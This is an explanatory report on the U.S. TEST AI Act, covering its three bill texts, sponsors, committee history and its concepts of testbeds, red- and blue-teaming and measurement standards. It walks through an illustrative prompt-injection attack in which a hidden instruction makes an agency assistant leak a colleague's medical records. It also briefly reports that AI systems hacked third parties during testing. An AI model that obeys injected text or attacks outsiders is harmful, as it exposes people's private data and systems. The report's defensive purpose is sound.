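# The TEST AI Act and joint NIST–Department of Energy testbeds for evaluating AI

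## What the TEST AI Act is and which law it builds on

The Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence Act, or TEST AI Act, is a U.S. Senate bill on how the federal government tests AI systems. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department, to work with the Department of Energy on testbeds for AI. A testbed is a physical or virtual facility or mechanism equipped for rigorous tests that others can repeat. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced the first version with colleagues from both parties in October 2023, and the current version in May 2025.

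Congress has not enacted any version of the TEST AI Act. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of AI bills, still listed the current bill, S. 1633, as "Introduced" on August 3, 2026. LegiList's *TEST AI Act of 2025* records only the bill's introduction and its referral to a committee, both on May 7, 2025. Little time remains before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027. In September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for acting on AI before the November midterm elections was "essentially shut", although a few senators were still trying.

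The TEST AI Act gives instructions only to federal agencies. It would not require AI companies to hand over models for testing or give any agency the power to keep a model off the market. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, was before the Senate at the same time and is much more forceful. It would set up an evaluation program within the Department of Energy and, according to Steptoe's summary, require developers of advanced AI to take part. The TEST AI Act deals with the more basic issue of the government's own ability to test AI well.

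### Why two agencies

NIST specializes in measurement. Laboratories and manufacturers buy reference materials from it, which are samples whose properties NIST has carefully measured, and pay it to calibrate their instruments, so that measurements made in different places agree. The equivalent for AI would be an agreed way to measure, for example, how readily a system leaks private data, so that two testers get the same result for the same system. NIST also writes guidelines and takes part in the bodies that set technical standards. It does not regulate AI companies, and even its risk management framework, a guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, is voluntary by statute.

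In a recent example of this work, NIST launched a program called AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026. It did not need the TEST AI Act to start the program. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST will supply exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas. Such data are useful because a model that was trained on a test's questions can score well without having the skill being tested. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) describes the program as a testbed and gives its first subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety.

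The Department of Energy grew partly out of the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, and it is still responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. It also owns 17 National Laboratories, and contractors run most of them. Three of the laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) work mainly on nuclear weapons, while others do physics, biology or energy research. The laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, staff with security clearances, and buildings for classified work. According to its overview, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the department and its laboratories are combining supercomputing power, scientific data and AI capabilities into one system under the Genesis Mission, the department's current AI initiative.

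To test whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, the government needs testers who can tell which of its answers are correct and which of the correct ones are dangerous. Much of the knowledge they need for that is classified. NIST would have to borrow experts and secure rooms, and perhaps computers for a large model, all of which the National Laboratories have. One weapons expert's verdict on one model is hard to compare with another expert's verdict on a different model unless both followed the same method, and NIST develops such methods.

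The first version of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023), follows this reasoning closely. It would give NIST and other agencies access to the Department of Energy's "resources, personnel, and facilities" and provide for a classified testbed "as necessary". The misuse of most concern in the bill is the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

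NIST and the Department of Energy had already begun to cooperate, so they may not need a statute to do so. The sponsors' 2025 announcement, carried by Capitol Releases, says the bill aims in part to "codify the ongoing collaboration" between them, or write it into law. How much that would change depends on what the law already provides.

### Section 22A(g), the existing law

Congress gave NIST its statutory mission in AI on January 1, 2021, through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which passed as one division of that year's defense authorization act. The initiative act added section 22A (15 U.S.C. 278h-1) to the NIST Act, the agency's governing statute. On August 9, 2022, the CHIPS and Science Act added a subsection on testbeds, (g), to that section.

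That subsection is a single sentence in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. Under it, "the Director may establish testbeds, including in virtual environments", in coordination "with other Federal agencies as appropriate", the private sector and universities. The testbeds are meant to support robust and trustworthy AI and machine learning systems. They can include testbeds that examine the weaknesses and conditions that may lead such systems to fail or malfunction, or expose them to attack.

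Section 22A permits NIST to establish AI testbeds but does not specifically require it to. In federal statutes "shall" normally creates a duty and "may" a choice, and the section uses both. NIST "shall" advance frameworks and standards for AI, and its Director "shall" work on the risk management framework, but the Director "may" support measurement research, produce datasets and establish testbeds. A future Director could therefore close every NIST AI testbed without violating subsection (g). Under a neighboring provision, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Artificial intelligence*, the Director "shall continue to support" the development of AI and data science, but that duty is far more general.

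The long title of the 2023 TEST AI Act, its formal statement of purpose, begins "To improve the requirement for the Director" to establish testbeds. But the subsection it would have amended contains no such requirement, so the bill would have created one.

Subsection (g) also does not name the Department of Energy. The department is covered only as one of the "other Federal agencies", and "as appropriate" allows NIST to proceed without it. Congress was evidently aware of the department's relevance to AI, because subsection (c), on the risk management framework, names it as a collaborator alongside the National Science Foundation. The testbed provision does not address classified testing, whether NIST staff may use the National Laboratories, or how the two agencies would agree on who does what. It sets no deadline or minimum number of testbeds, and it does not require NIST to report the results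 to Congress.

Section 22A authorized $64 million for NIST's work under the section in fiscal year 2021, rising by about 10 percent a year to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025, with no figure for any later year. An authorization only states how much Congress may provide. Congress provides the funds through separate appropriations acts and often keeps funding programs whose authorizations have expired, so the gap after 2025 does not by itself stop NIST from working on AI. But a new duty under the TEST AI Act would have no authorized funding, because none of the bill's three versions authorizes any money of its own. The 2025 version comes closest by requiring the Director to report to Congress, after the first testbed demonstration, on the resources, funding or staff needed to continue.

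On paper, the main things the Act could add to existing law are a duty for NIST to work with the Department of Energy and a claim on the department's facilities. These would matter because optional cooperation can end when an agency's leadership or priorities change, whereas Congress can hold agencies to a duty. But an unfunded duty can go unmet for years, and the 2023 version of the Act provided neither funding nor a deadline.

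### The three texts

Senators have put the bill forward in three forms, and they differ enough that "the TEST AI Act" can mean quite different programs.

The 2023 text would rewrite subsection (g) to require NIST to establish testbeds in coordination with the Secretary of Energy. The 2024 text, printed beneath the struck-out original in the U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2024), would repeal subsection (g) and have NIST and the Department of Energy jointly run a pilot program that ends seven years after enactment. The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025) would leave subsection (g) unchanged and create a separate pilot, led by NIST, that uses testbeds to develop measurement standards. These are agreed ways to measure a property of an AI system so that results can be compared.

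| Text | Bill number | Date | Stage reached | Main instruction | Effect on section 22A(g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 text | S. 3162, as introduced | October 30, 2023 | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, which replaced it | NIST to establish testbeds, coordinating with the Department of Energy | Rewrites it as a duty |
| 2024 text | S. 3162, as reported | December 17, 2024 | On the Senate calendar; lapsed without a floor vote | NIST and the Department of Energy to run a joint pilot and set up one or more testbeds | Repeals it |
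| 2025 text | S. 1633, as introduced | May 7, 2025 | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee; still at that stage in August 2026 | NIST to lead a pilot that uses testbeds to develop measurement standards | Leaves it in place |

The 2024 text would have permanently repealed NIST's express permission to build AI testbeds, while the joint pilot would have ended after seven years. Unless Congress acted again, NIST would then have had neither the program nor the permission. It could probably have continued much of the work under subsection (b), which lets the Director support measurement research on matters such as safety, robustness and benchmarks. Still, a bill meant to strengthen federal AI testing could have left NIST with less explicit authority than it had before. The 2025 text does not have this problem.

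### How a Senate bill advances and how it lapses

The Senate normally refers a newly introduced bill to the committee that handles its subject. S. 3162 and S. 1633 both went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which oversees NIST. Most bills go no further. The committee's chair largely controls which bills it considers, and a bill the chair leaves aside can fail without a vote. PolicySoup's *TEST AI Act of 2025* lists no hearings, committee meetings or amendments for S. 1633.

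If the committee takes up a bill, its members can change a few words or replace the whole text. A complete replacement is called an "amendment in the nature of a substitute". The bill keeps its number, which is why S. 3162 has two texts. S. 3162 also kept its long title, so the 2024 text still has "improve the requirement" in its title, though it ends by repealing the testbed subsection.

The committee then votes on whether to order the bill reported, that is, to send it to the full Senate. It ordered S. 3162 reported on July 31, 2024, according to the timeline in The Lobby News' *TEST AI Act of 2024*. Reporting the bill is a later formal step, which the committee took on December 17. Committees often attach a written report that explains their reasoning, but this one did not, which makes it harder to work out why the members rewrote the bill so thoroughly.

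A reported bill goes onto the Senate calendar, a numbered list of measures available for debate and a vote. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Calendars for March 23, 2026* (2026) lists S. 3162 as number 722 under the heading "General Orders", which covers measures that committees have reported or that the Senate has placed there directly. A place on the list doesn't set a date for debate, and the majority leader mostly decides which bills the Senate takes up. To become law, a bill must then pass both the Senate and the House of Representatives in identical form and go to the president, who can sign or veto it.

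A bill that does not complete the process within a single two-year Congress lapses, even if it has reached the calendar. The 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, 17 days after S. 3162 reached the calendar. AGORA's *TEST AI Act of 2023*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, therefore marks the bill "now defunct". The Lobby News's label of "Active", with the votes in both chambers "Pending", is out of date.

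Sponsors of a lapsed bill who want to continue must introduce a new bill and start again in committee. Luján and the remaining sponsors did so with S. 1633 after S. 3162 lapsed. S. 1633 will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first. Anyone can reuse the wording of a lapsed bill, and senators can also put the same idea into a larger bill with better prospects, as they did with a joint testbed program in the Future of AI Innovation Act.

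## Who sponsored the bill and how far it got

Three Democrats and three Republicans have sponsored the TEST AI Act. Luján introduced the 2023 text with Dick Durbin, John Thune, Marsha Blackburn and Jim Risch. Peter Welch joined later and is named on the text that the committee reported in December 2024. All of them except Thune, who had become Senate majority leader in January 2025, sponsored the 2025 text.

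| Senator | Party and state | National Laboratories in the state | Leads the Senate National Labs Caucus | Bills sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Ray Luján | Democrat, New Mexico | Los Alamos, Sandia | Yes | S. 3162 and S. 1633 |
| Dick Durbin | Democrat, Illinois | Argonne, Fermilab | Yes | S. 3162 and S. 1633 |
| Marsha Blackburn | Republican, Tennessee | Oak Ridge | Yes | S. 3162 and S. 1633 |
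| Jim Risch | Republican, Idaho | Idaho | Yes | S. 3162 and S. 1633 |
| John Thune | Republican, South Dakota | None | No | S. 3162 |
| Peter Welch | Democrat, Vermont | None | No | S. 3162 (joined later) and S. 1633 |

The current bill does not seem to have gained any cosponsors since its introduction. In April 2026, the American Institute of Physics tracking page *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST) AI Act* showed two Republican and two Democratic cosponsors, which matches the four senators who joined Luján at the start.

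The bill also seems to have no companion, a matching bill in the House of Representatives. The legislative tracker LegiPlex listed none as of September 2025. The House can take up a Senate bill without a companion, but having one lets House committees start work earlier and shows that the bill has support there. Another bill from Luján and Durbin, on repairing and upgrading the National Laboratories, does have a companion. Representative Bill Foster of Illinois leads it, according to Senator Luján's office in *Luján, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Restore and Modernize National Labs*.

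### The reasons the sponsors gave

Senator Luján argued in 2023 that AI had reached every sector and that the country could not ignore its weaknesses. In his office's announcement, *Luján, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems*, he listed these weaknesses as inaccurate or biased data, malicious attacks, and "misuse by our adversaries". He said government testbeds would "harness the talent of our National Laboratories" to deal with these problems.

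A one-page summary from Senator Luján's office, *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST) AI Act*, is more specific about the attacks. It gives the example of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in a model's training data, and warns that AI systems can leak sensitive or classified data. It calls the Department of Energy the only federal agency with the computing and data needed to build and test advanced AI. "Only" may be too strong, since the Defense Department also has supercomputers, but the claim explains why Luján wanted more than a NIST program.

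The other sponsors emphasized different things. Risch was most worried about "malevolent actors" exploiting AI. In his office's *Risch, Luján Introduce Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems* (2023), he described the Idaho National Laboratory as already a leader in national security and cybersecurity. Durbin said that any new technology needs thorough testing. Blackburn wanted NIST and the laboratories to make the AI that federal agencies use more trustworthy, according to her office's *Blackburn, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems* (2023). Thune mentioned no dangers in his statement and said the bill would "help bolster AI capabilities and tools". The 2023 text covered both advancing AI tools and preventing their misuse, so it was broad enough to include all of these aims.

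By 2025 the sponsors had softened some of their language. Senator Durbin had said in 2023 that testbeds would help "outline necessary oversight". In his office's 2025 announcement, *Durbin, Luján Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Improve AI Testing*, he spoke instead of "necessary guardrails". The announcement also added a new aim, to "build trust and confidence" among people who use AI. The bill changed in the same direction, from a 2023 text that refers to federal oversight of commercial AI to a 2025 text that does not use the word "oversight".

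Welch's reasons appear only in the announcement from Senator Luján's office, *Luján, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems* (2025). He wanted tools to manage AI's risks, including support for federal research at universities. The bill itself provides no research grants, though academics could serve on an advisory group.

### The National Labs Caucus

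Luján, Durbin, Blackburn and Risch also lead the Senate National Labs Caucus, an informal group of members with a shared interest and no formal power over legislation. They announced the caucus on May 31, 2023, five months before they introduced the TEST AI Act. They were reviving an earlier caucus, which Durbin, Risch and colleagues (2023) told other senators in their letter of invitation "has not convened in several years". Blackburn's office later wrote that the four had "launched" it.

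The caucus would begin with events and briefings on what the laboratories can do. It would also work with a similar House group to find legislation that would "elevate the Labs' visibility", according to Senator Durbin's office in *Durbin, Luján, Risch, And Blackburn Announce New Senate National Labs Caucus* (2023). The trade publication Exchange Monitor described the caucus more bluntly, as a group that would advocate for the laboratories, in *U.S. Senators form caucus dedicated to advocating for DOE labs* (2023).

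Some of these senators had been doing that for years. In 2021 Risch and Luján led a letter to the Senate's leaders complaining that the Endless Frontier Act, a large research funding bill, did not "invest in or strengthen" the work of the department and its laboratories, according to *Risch, Luján Lead Bipartisan Letter in Support of National Labs* (2021), from Senator Risch's office. Durbin also signed, and *Duckworth, Durbin Join Bipartisan Letter in Support of National Labs* (2021), from Senator Duckworth's office, mentioned Fermilab in Illinois. The Endless Frontier Act later grew into the CHIPS and Science Act, which contains NIST's testbed provision. In 2023 Risch, Luján and Durbin sponsored a bill to add the Department of Energy to that provision.

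All four caucus leaders have at least one National Laboratory in their state, and the laboratories are large employers. The drafting also gives some reason for suspicion, because institutions that stood to gain a role helped to shape the bill. Luján's office said he had spent several months developing it with NIST, the Department of Energy and laboratories including Sandia and Los Alamos. The bill would not give them any money directly, but a legal duty would help them request funding later.

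There are also good reasons to doubt that the bill was mainly a favor to the laboratories. It names none of them, and Thune and Welch supported it without having a laboratory in their states. NIST needs the laboratories' help for some AI tests, so a senator with no local interest could have written much the same bill. The 2025 text also gives NIST the lead, which would be an odd choice if the sponsors mostly wanted work for the laboratories. The home-state connection probably explains why these senators thought of the laboratories when they turned to AI testing, but we can infer much less from it about whether they were sincere about the risks.

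### The vote in committee

The Senate Commerce Committee took up S. 3162 on July 31, 2024, nine months after the bill was introduced. Four of its sponsors (Luján, Thune, Blackburn and Welch) sat on the committee. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the committee, put the bill on the agenda for an executive session, a meeting at which members amend and vote on bills. She said at the start that they would consider 33 bills that day.

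In an automatic transcript published by Forbes, Cantwell describes the TEST AI Act in one sentence, as a bill that would "formally authorize" a pilot program on AI testbeds run by NIST and the Department of Energy. Nobody debated it. Near the end of the session, the committee approved it through a single motion covering 24 bills. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) lists this as a voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted.

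Members insisted on a recorded vote for another AI bill, the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to shared computing and data, and it passed 19 to 7. The voice vote on the TEST AI Act shows that no member thought the bill worth contesting, but not how many wanted it.

Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, was the main critic of the AI bills that day. He warned of "heavy-handed AI regulation" and argued that large companies were exaggerating the dangers of AI to win rules that would hold back their competitors. Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) reports that he offered several amendments to limit federal oversight. The committee rejected all four that received recorded votes, but these were amendments to other bills, mostly the broader Future of AI Innovation Act, which the committee also approved that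 day.

After the votes, Cruz said that many of the bills he had let through by voice vote "still need considerable work", and that he would not support a number of them on the Senate floor until that work was done. He did not say which ones, but the TEST AI Act may not have been among them. Cruz had said that AI laws should be "incremental and targeted" and had named cybersecurity weaknesses as a risk worth acting on now. The new version of the bill was a limited pilot focused largely on such weaknesses, and it included one of his own amendments.

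### Screening foreign visitors to the laboratories

Luján and Thune wrote almost all of the 2024 text. Their proposed replacement, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024), already contained the joint pilot, the seven-year limit and the repeal of NIST's existing testbed provision, and the committee later reported these parts unchanged. So the sponsors, not the committee, turned a permanent duty into a temporary experiment. Opponents may have pressed them to do it, but the committee's discussion shows no sign of that.

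The only substantive difference between the two versions is the subsection on research security. In Luján and Thune's version, it was one sentence requiring the pilot to follow research-security rules that Congress had passed in 2022. In the reported version, it takes up about half the text and sets up a system for screening foreign visitors to the National Laboratories.

The system would apply to citizens of countries that the U.S. intelligence agencies' 2024 threat assessment identified as direct threats to national security, if they asked for access to a laboratory's premises, information or technology. It would not cover employees of the Department of Energy or of the contractor running the laboratory. The department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence would write a policy for judging the risk these visitors pose. If the office had reason to believe that someone was gathering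 information for a foreign adversary, or had information that the person was a counterintelligence risk, it would have to advise the laboratory and, where appropriate, recommend precautions.

The laboratory could still let the visitor in. But the Secretary of Energy would have to report to sixteen congressional committees every three months on how many of these visitors each laboratory had admitted, how often the office had given advice, and how often a laboratory had acted against it. Laboratory directors would have a strong incentive to follow the advice, even without a legal duty.

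The GATE Act, a separate proposal in Congress, is much stricter than the screening in the TEST AI Act. According to the Washington Free Beacon, it would ban visitors from certain countries unless the Secretary of Energy granted a waiver.

The screening is also an odd fit for a bill about testing AI, because it would have covered visitors to every National Laboratory, including those who came to study batteries or particle physics. The 2024 text would have ended the AI pilot after seven years but set no end date for the screening, so the visitor rules could have outlasted the testbeds.

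Cruz probably proposed adding the screening system. The committee's motion was to approve S. 3162 with the Luján–Thune replacement and one other amendment, which appears in the transcript as "Cruise 4, as modified". Cruz's name is misspelled the same way elsewhere in the transcript, and the screening system is the only substantial change to the replacement text. The wording of Cruz's amendment is not in either source, so this is an inference from the motion and the two versions.

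Whoever proposed the subsection seems to have taken its language from somewhere else. It requires the Secretary of Energy to count advice given "in accordance with subsection (e)", but subsection (e) of the TEST AI Act covers the agreement between the two departments. Copying from a bill whose subsections are lettered differently could easily cause that mistake.

A likely source is that year's intelligence authorization bill, which set policy for the intelligence agencies. On the day of the committee's vote, the Congressional Record (2024) printed a version with a section titled "Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence review of visitors and assignees". A section with the same title became law in December 2024 as part of the annual defense act, and it appears in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025).

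The sponsors dropped the screening system from the 2025 text, most likely because Congress had already dealt with the subject. The only remaining provision on foreign nationals bars citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from joining the bill's advisory group.

### A slow report and a new start

The committee took four and a half months after its vote to report the bill formally, which used up most of the time left in that Congress. Sokler, Hecht and Fjeld (2024), in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills*, had already rated the chance of passing the bills in an election year as very slim, although they noted that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had talked about openings in September and December. By the time the committee reported S. 3162 in mid-December, both openings had nearly passed.

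Republicans had taken control of the Senate by the time Luján introduced the 2025 text. Cruz now chaired the committee and Thune was majority leader, so both had far more say over this text than over the 2024 one, which they had helped shape. Their positions have not helped the bill advance so far.

If the bill lapses in January, its supporters will also have to replace Durbin, one of its original sponsors and a co-leader of the caucus. He did not run for reelection in 2026 and will leave the Senate when this Congress ends.

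### Support, objections and cost

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates stronger AI policy, gave the only outside endorsement in the sponsors' announcements. Its president, Brad Carson, called the 2025 text "a step towards transparency and accountability" and warned that organizations were using AI in high-stakes settings "without independent oversight or clear standards". The bill would help with standards but do much less about oversight, because it applies to AI that federal agencies use and does not allow NIST to stop an agency from using a system that tests badly.

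The same group was behind a letter, signed by more than 40 companies and organizations, that Cantwell put into the record at the 2024 committee session. According to Cantwell, the signers were asking Congress to authorize the AI Safety Institute, NIST's center for testing advanced AI. That proposal was in the Future of AI Innovation Act, so the letter does not necessarily show support for the TEST AI Act. The 2023 announcements do not quote any outside supporters, and neither NIST nor the Department of Energy seems to have taken a public position on any version of the bill.

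No one is on record objecting specifically to the TEST AI Act either. Cruz's general warning comes closest. The bill has probably escaped criticism in part because it places no requirements on companies, which gives them little reason to lobby against it. They also have little reason to lobby for it, and a lack of strong supporters can keep a bill in committee as long as powerful opposition can.

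The records of the two bills do not show a cost estimate. The Congressional Budget Office normally prepares one when a committee reports a bill, and Senate committees usually print it in their written report, but S. 3162 had no written report. Senators therefore had no official figure for the cost of a joint testbed. The cost could vary widely because the 2024 text allowed for either testing AI in a laboratory's existing secure rooms and computers or building a new classified facility, which would be far more expensive.

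## What the bill means by a testbed, red-teaming and a measurement standard

The 2023 text would require NIST to build testbeds but does not define the term. It lists their purposes, such as examining how people might misuse AI, and leaves the rest to the agencies. A testbed could be a web page that gives chatbots a fixed quiz or a guarded building full of supercomputers.

Both later texts define a testbed, in wording that seems to come from an executive order on AI that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, the day Luján introduced the bill. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a testbed as a facility or mechanism equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of tools and technologies, to help evaluate their "functionality, usability, and performance". The 2024 text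 is nearly identical, except that it drops "transparent" and replaces "usability" with "security". The 2025 text, which came a few months after President Trump revoked the order, keeps "security" and restores "transparent".

### Rigorous, replicable and transparent

A "facility or mechanism" does not have to be a building. Dioptra, free software that NIST released in July 2024, would probably qualify. It measures how much certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance.

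"Replicable" means that another tester can repeat the test and get the same result. This is harder with AI than with steel, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and its developer may update it between tests. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), therefore asks testers to report the system's exact version and settings and the uncertainty in its score. In the post's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, it could be expected to score from 74 to 89 percent, so another model's score of 87 percent may not mean that it is better.

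Neither definition requires a testbed to contain the system under test, so a testbed could meet the definition and still let the system attack someone outside it. The word "security" in the bill refers to the security of the tool under test. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) describes disclosures in the summer of 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked third parties during testing. NIST would presumably take precautions against such attacks anyway.

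The 2025 text does not explain what "transparent" requires, or who must be able to see the testing. Even for unclassified tests, publishing everything would let developers train their models on the questions, and might reveal dangerous instructions if a test checks whether a model helps people build weapons. Publishing a classified test in full would also be illegal.

The Canadian post suggests a workable reading of "transparent", in which different audiences see different amounts. The public would learn how the testers built and checked a test, perhaps with some made-up examples. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more, and the system's owner would get the details of its weaknesses. Under this reading, a classified test could count as transparent if cleared reviewers from outside the testing team could inspect the data and scoring, and the public could read about the method and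 its limits. But a cautious official could take the word to rule out classified testbeds. The 2024 text avoids this problem because it omits the word and expressly allows a classified testbed.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, already combines secret questions with public results. NIST (2026) calls it a "sequestered testbed". Outside organizations supply datasets that nobody else can access, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data and publishes each model's scores with the task, the metric and the uncertainty. The program started with only three tests and results from one model. NIST eventually wants to include sensitive but unclassified government data.

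The White House has been much less open about its own plans for testing. On August 3, 2026, it announced that it had finalized a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not release the document or the metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). If NIST ran its testbeds that way, the word "transparent" in the bill would at least give Congress grounds to object.

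### Red-teaming and blue-teaming

Red-teaming and blue-teaming appear only in the 2024 text. It defines red-teaming as "structured adversarial testing efforts", meaning that testers try to make a system fail, as an attacker would. The executive order's fuller definition gives examples of what red teams look for, including discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behavior.

NIST's glossary entry *blue team* gives the term's two meanings in cybersecurity. The first is a group that defends a network against mock attackers in an exercise, usually over a long period and with neutral referees. The second is a group of outside reviewers who look for weaknesses in a customer's network and recommend fixes. The 2024 text of the bill takes the second definition almost word for word, replacing the network with an AI system. An analysis of the bill by the advocacy group Encode describes blue-teaming as live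 defense, in which a team watches logs and responds to attackers, but the bill's definition does not require that.

An example shows how the two jobs differ. Suppose an agency has an AI assistant that answers employees' questions from the agency's files. A red team submits a public comment containing a hidden instruction to include any personnel records the assistant can find. When an employee asks for a summary of the public comments, the reply includes details of a colleague's medical leave. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the assistant follows instructions in text it should only read.

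The blue team then looks for the cause and finds that the assistant searches the files with an administrator's access, no matter who is asking. The team proposes that the assistant search only the files that the employee may open. The blue team may not be able to stop the assistant from following hidden instructions, but the new limit greatly reduces what an attacker can get. The red team can then try again. Blue teams also often go in before the red team, according to NIST's glossary, so that the network is as secure as possible when the attacks begin.

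Encode argues that blue-teaming makes the results of red-teaming more useful, which seems right, because a list of successful attacks does not show the agency what to change. The group also found far less research on blue-teaming, with 140 Google Scholar results for "blue-teaming AI" against 4,080 for "red-teaming AI". The real gap is probably smaller, since much research on defending AI systems doesn't use the term.

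The 2025 text mentions neither practice. NIST could still attack systems under it, because the properties it lists include how prone a system is to leaking data. But the pilot would produce a way to measure the leaks, and nobody would be required to help the agency fix them.

### What a measurement standard would be

The 2025 text does not define "measurement standard", but the term has a precise meaning in metrology, the science of measurement. JCGM's *measurement standard*, an entry in the field's international vocabulary, defines the term as the realization of a quantity's definition, with a stated value and uncertainty, "used as a reference". One example is a one-kilogram weight whose mass is known to within about three millionths of a gram.

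NIST's introduction to the subject distinguishes measurement standards from documentary standards, which are written documents. NIST keeps the primary US standard for mass, an instrument called the Kibble balance. It uses the balance to weigh a reference mass, then uses that mass to calibrate other masses and scales. The chain of calibrations continues through state inspectors to the scale in a grocery store. Each step is recorded, so the weight of a shopper's grapes is traceable to NIST.

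AI reliability has no standard unit like the kilogram, and researchers do not agree on exactly what to measure. The bill must therefore use "measurement standard" in a looser sense. In practice, such a standard would probably consist of a written definition of the property being measured, a test procedure and scoring rules, which is closer to what NIST calls a documentary standard. A shared set of test questions could partly serve the purpose of a reference weight, as long as the questions stayed out of models' training data.

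The sponsors hoped these standards would spread beyond federal agencies. Senator Risch's office (2025) described the pilot as "laying the groundwork" for broader national standards. The bill would not require anyone to adopt them.

### How the 2025 text would develop standards

The 2025 text requires NIST to build and demonstrate an "iterative process". An advisory working group would first identify the properties that need standards and publish a strategy for developing them. NIST would choose one property, write a definition and a test for it, and run the test on a testbed. People from government, industry and universities would review the results. The word "iterative" implies that NIST would then revise the definition or the test and run the test again, though the bill doesn't describe this step. The bill also doesn't specify how well a standard has to work before NIST can stop revising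 it.

This is close to what government testing bodies already recommend. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to define what they are measuring before they test and to justify their choice of tasks. It also advises them to record any changes they make to the test between rounds, why they made them, and how the changes affected the results.

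The strategy must cover at least eight properties, which the bill names but does not define. The questions below therefore only illustrate what each could mean for the document assistant.

| Property in the 2025 text | A question it might raise about the document assistant |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Does it give the same correct answer when employees repeat a question? |
| Performance | How often does it find the right file in everyday use? |
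| Capability | What is the hardest task it can do with the best possible instructions? |
| Interpretability | Can employees find out why it gave a particular answer? |
| Security, including leaking data | How often can an attacker extract protected records? |
| Privacy | Can it combine harmless records into something private about a person? |
| Data bias | Do gaps in its data make its answers worse for some groups? |
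| Bounds for applicability and use cases | Which jobs should the agency not give it? |

Performance and capability call for different tests. To measure performance, testers should use the assistant the way employees do. To measure capability, they may need to rewrite the prompt several times because, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out, a model that does badly with a poor prompt might do well with a better one.

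The last property is more of a limit on where the other results apply than a quantity. An assistant that works well on travel claims may do badly on legal files, and an agency that sees only one good score could easily miss this.

Suppose NIST defines the leak rate as the share of attacks that get a protected record out of the assistant. In this example, which uses invented numbers, two laboratories each make 500 attempts on the same assistant. Laboratory A counts 20 leaks, or 4 percent, and Laboratory B counts 60, or 12 percent. Allowing for chance, A's result is consistent with a true rate of roughly 3 to 6 percent, and B's with roughly 9 to 15 percent. These ranges do not overlap, so the laboratories are probably not measuring the same thing.

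The reviewers compare the transcripts and find that the counts differed because Laboratory A counted only word-for-word copies of a record as leaks, while B also counted paraphrases. A paraphrase of someone's medical history can do as much harm as a copy, so NIST changes the definition of a leak to include both and writes a scoring guide with examples. In the next round, A finds 55 leaks and B again finds 60, a difference that chance can easily explain.

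An industry reviewer might still object that every attack came from an outsider, when the agency worries more about its own staff. NIST would then have to add attacks by insiders or state that the result doesn't cover them. Once the test is final, an agency could use it to compare this assistant with a rival that leaks in 3 percent of attempts. The standard would not set an acceptable leak rate, which depends on what is in the files.

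### What makes the program a pilot

A pilot is a trial that helps the government decide whether to do something permanently. The 2024 and 2025 texts both call for a pilot to assess, in the usual wording, the "feasibility and advisability" of an idea. The 2024 pilot would test whether to establish AI testbeds, and the 2025 pilot would test whether testbeds are a good way to develop measurement standards. The 2023 text would create a lasting duty instead of a pilot.

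Under the 2024 text, the pilot and the agreement between the two departments would end seven years after enactment. The agencies would have up to a year to start, so the pilot might run for only six years. They would have to agree on metrics for its success within a year of starting, and report to Congress on the results within three years of starting and annually after that. Congress would therefore have several reports before deciding whether to renew the program.

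The bill sets no separate effective date for its repeal of NIST's existing testbed provision, so the repeal would apply as soon as the bill became law. NIST could then have neither the old provision nor a pilot for up to a year at the start, as well as after the seven years. There was little reason for the repeal, since the pilot could have run alongside the old provision, as it would under the 2025 text.

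The 2025 text sets no end date. It requires only one report to Congress, which comes after the first demonstration and must recommend changes to the program. Without an end date, the program would not lapse through neglect, but Congress would never have to decide whether the pilot had succeeded.

### Whether standards or attacks should come first

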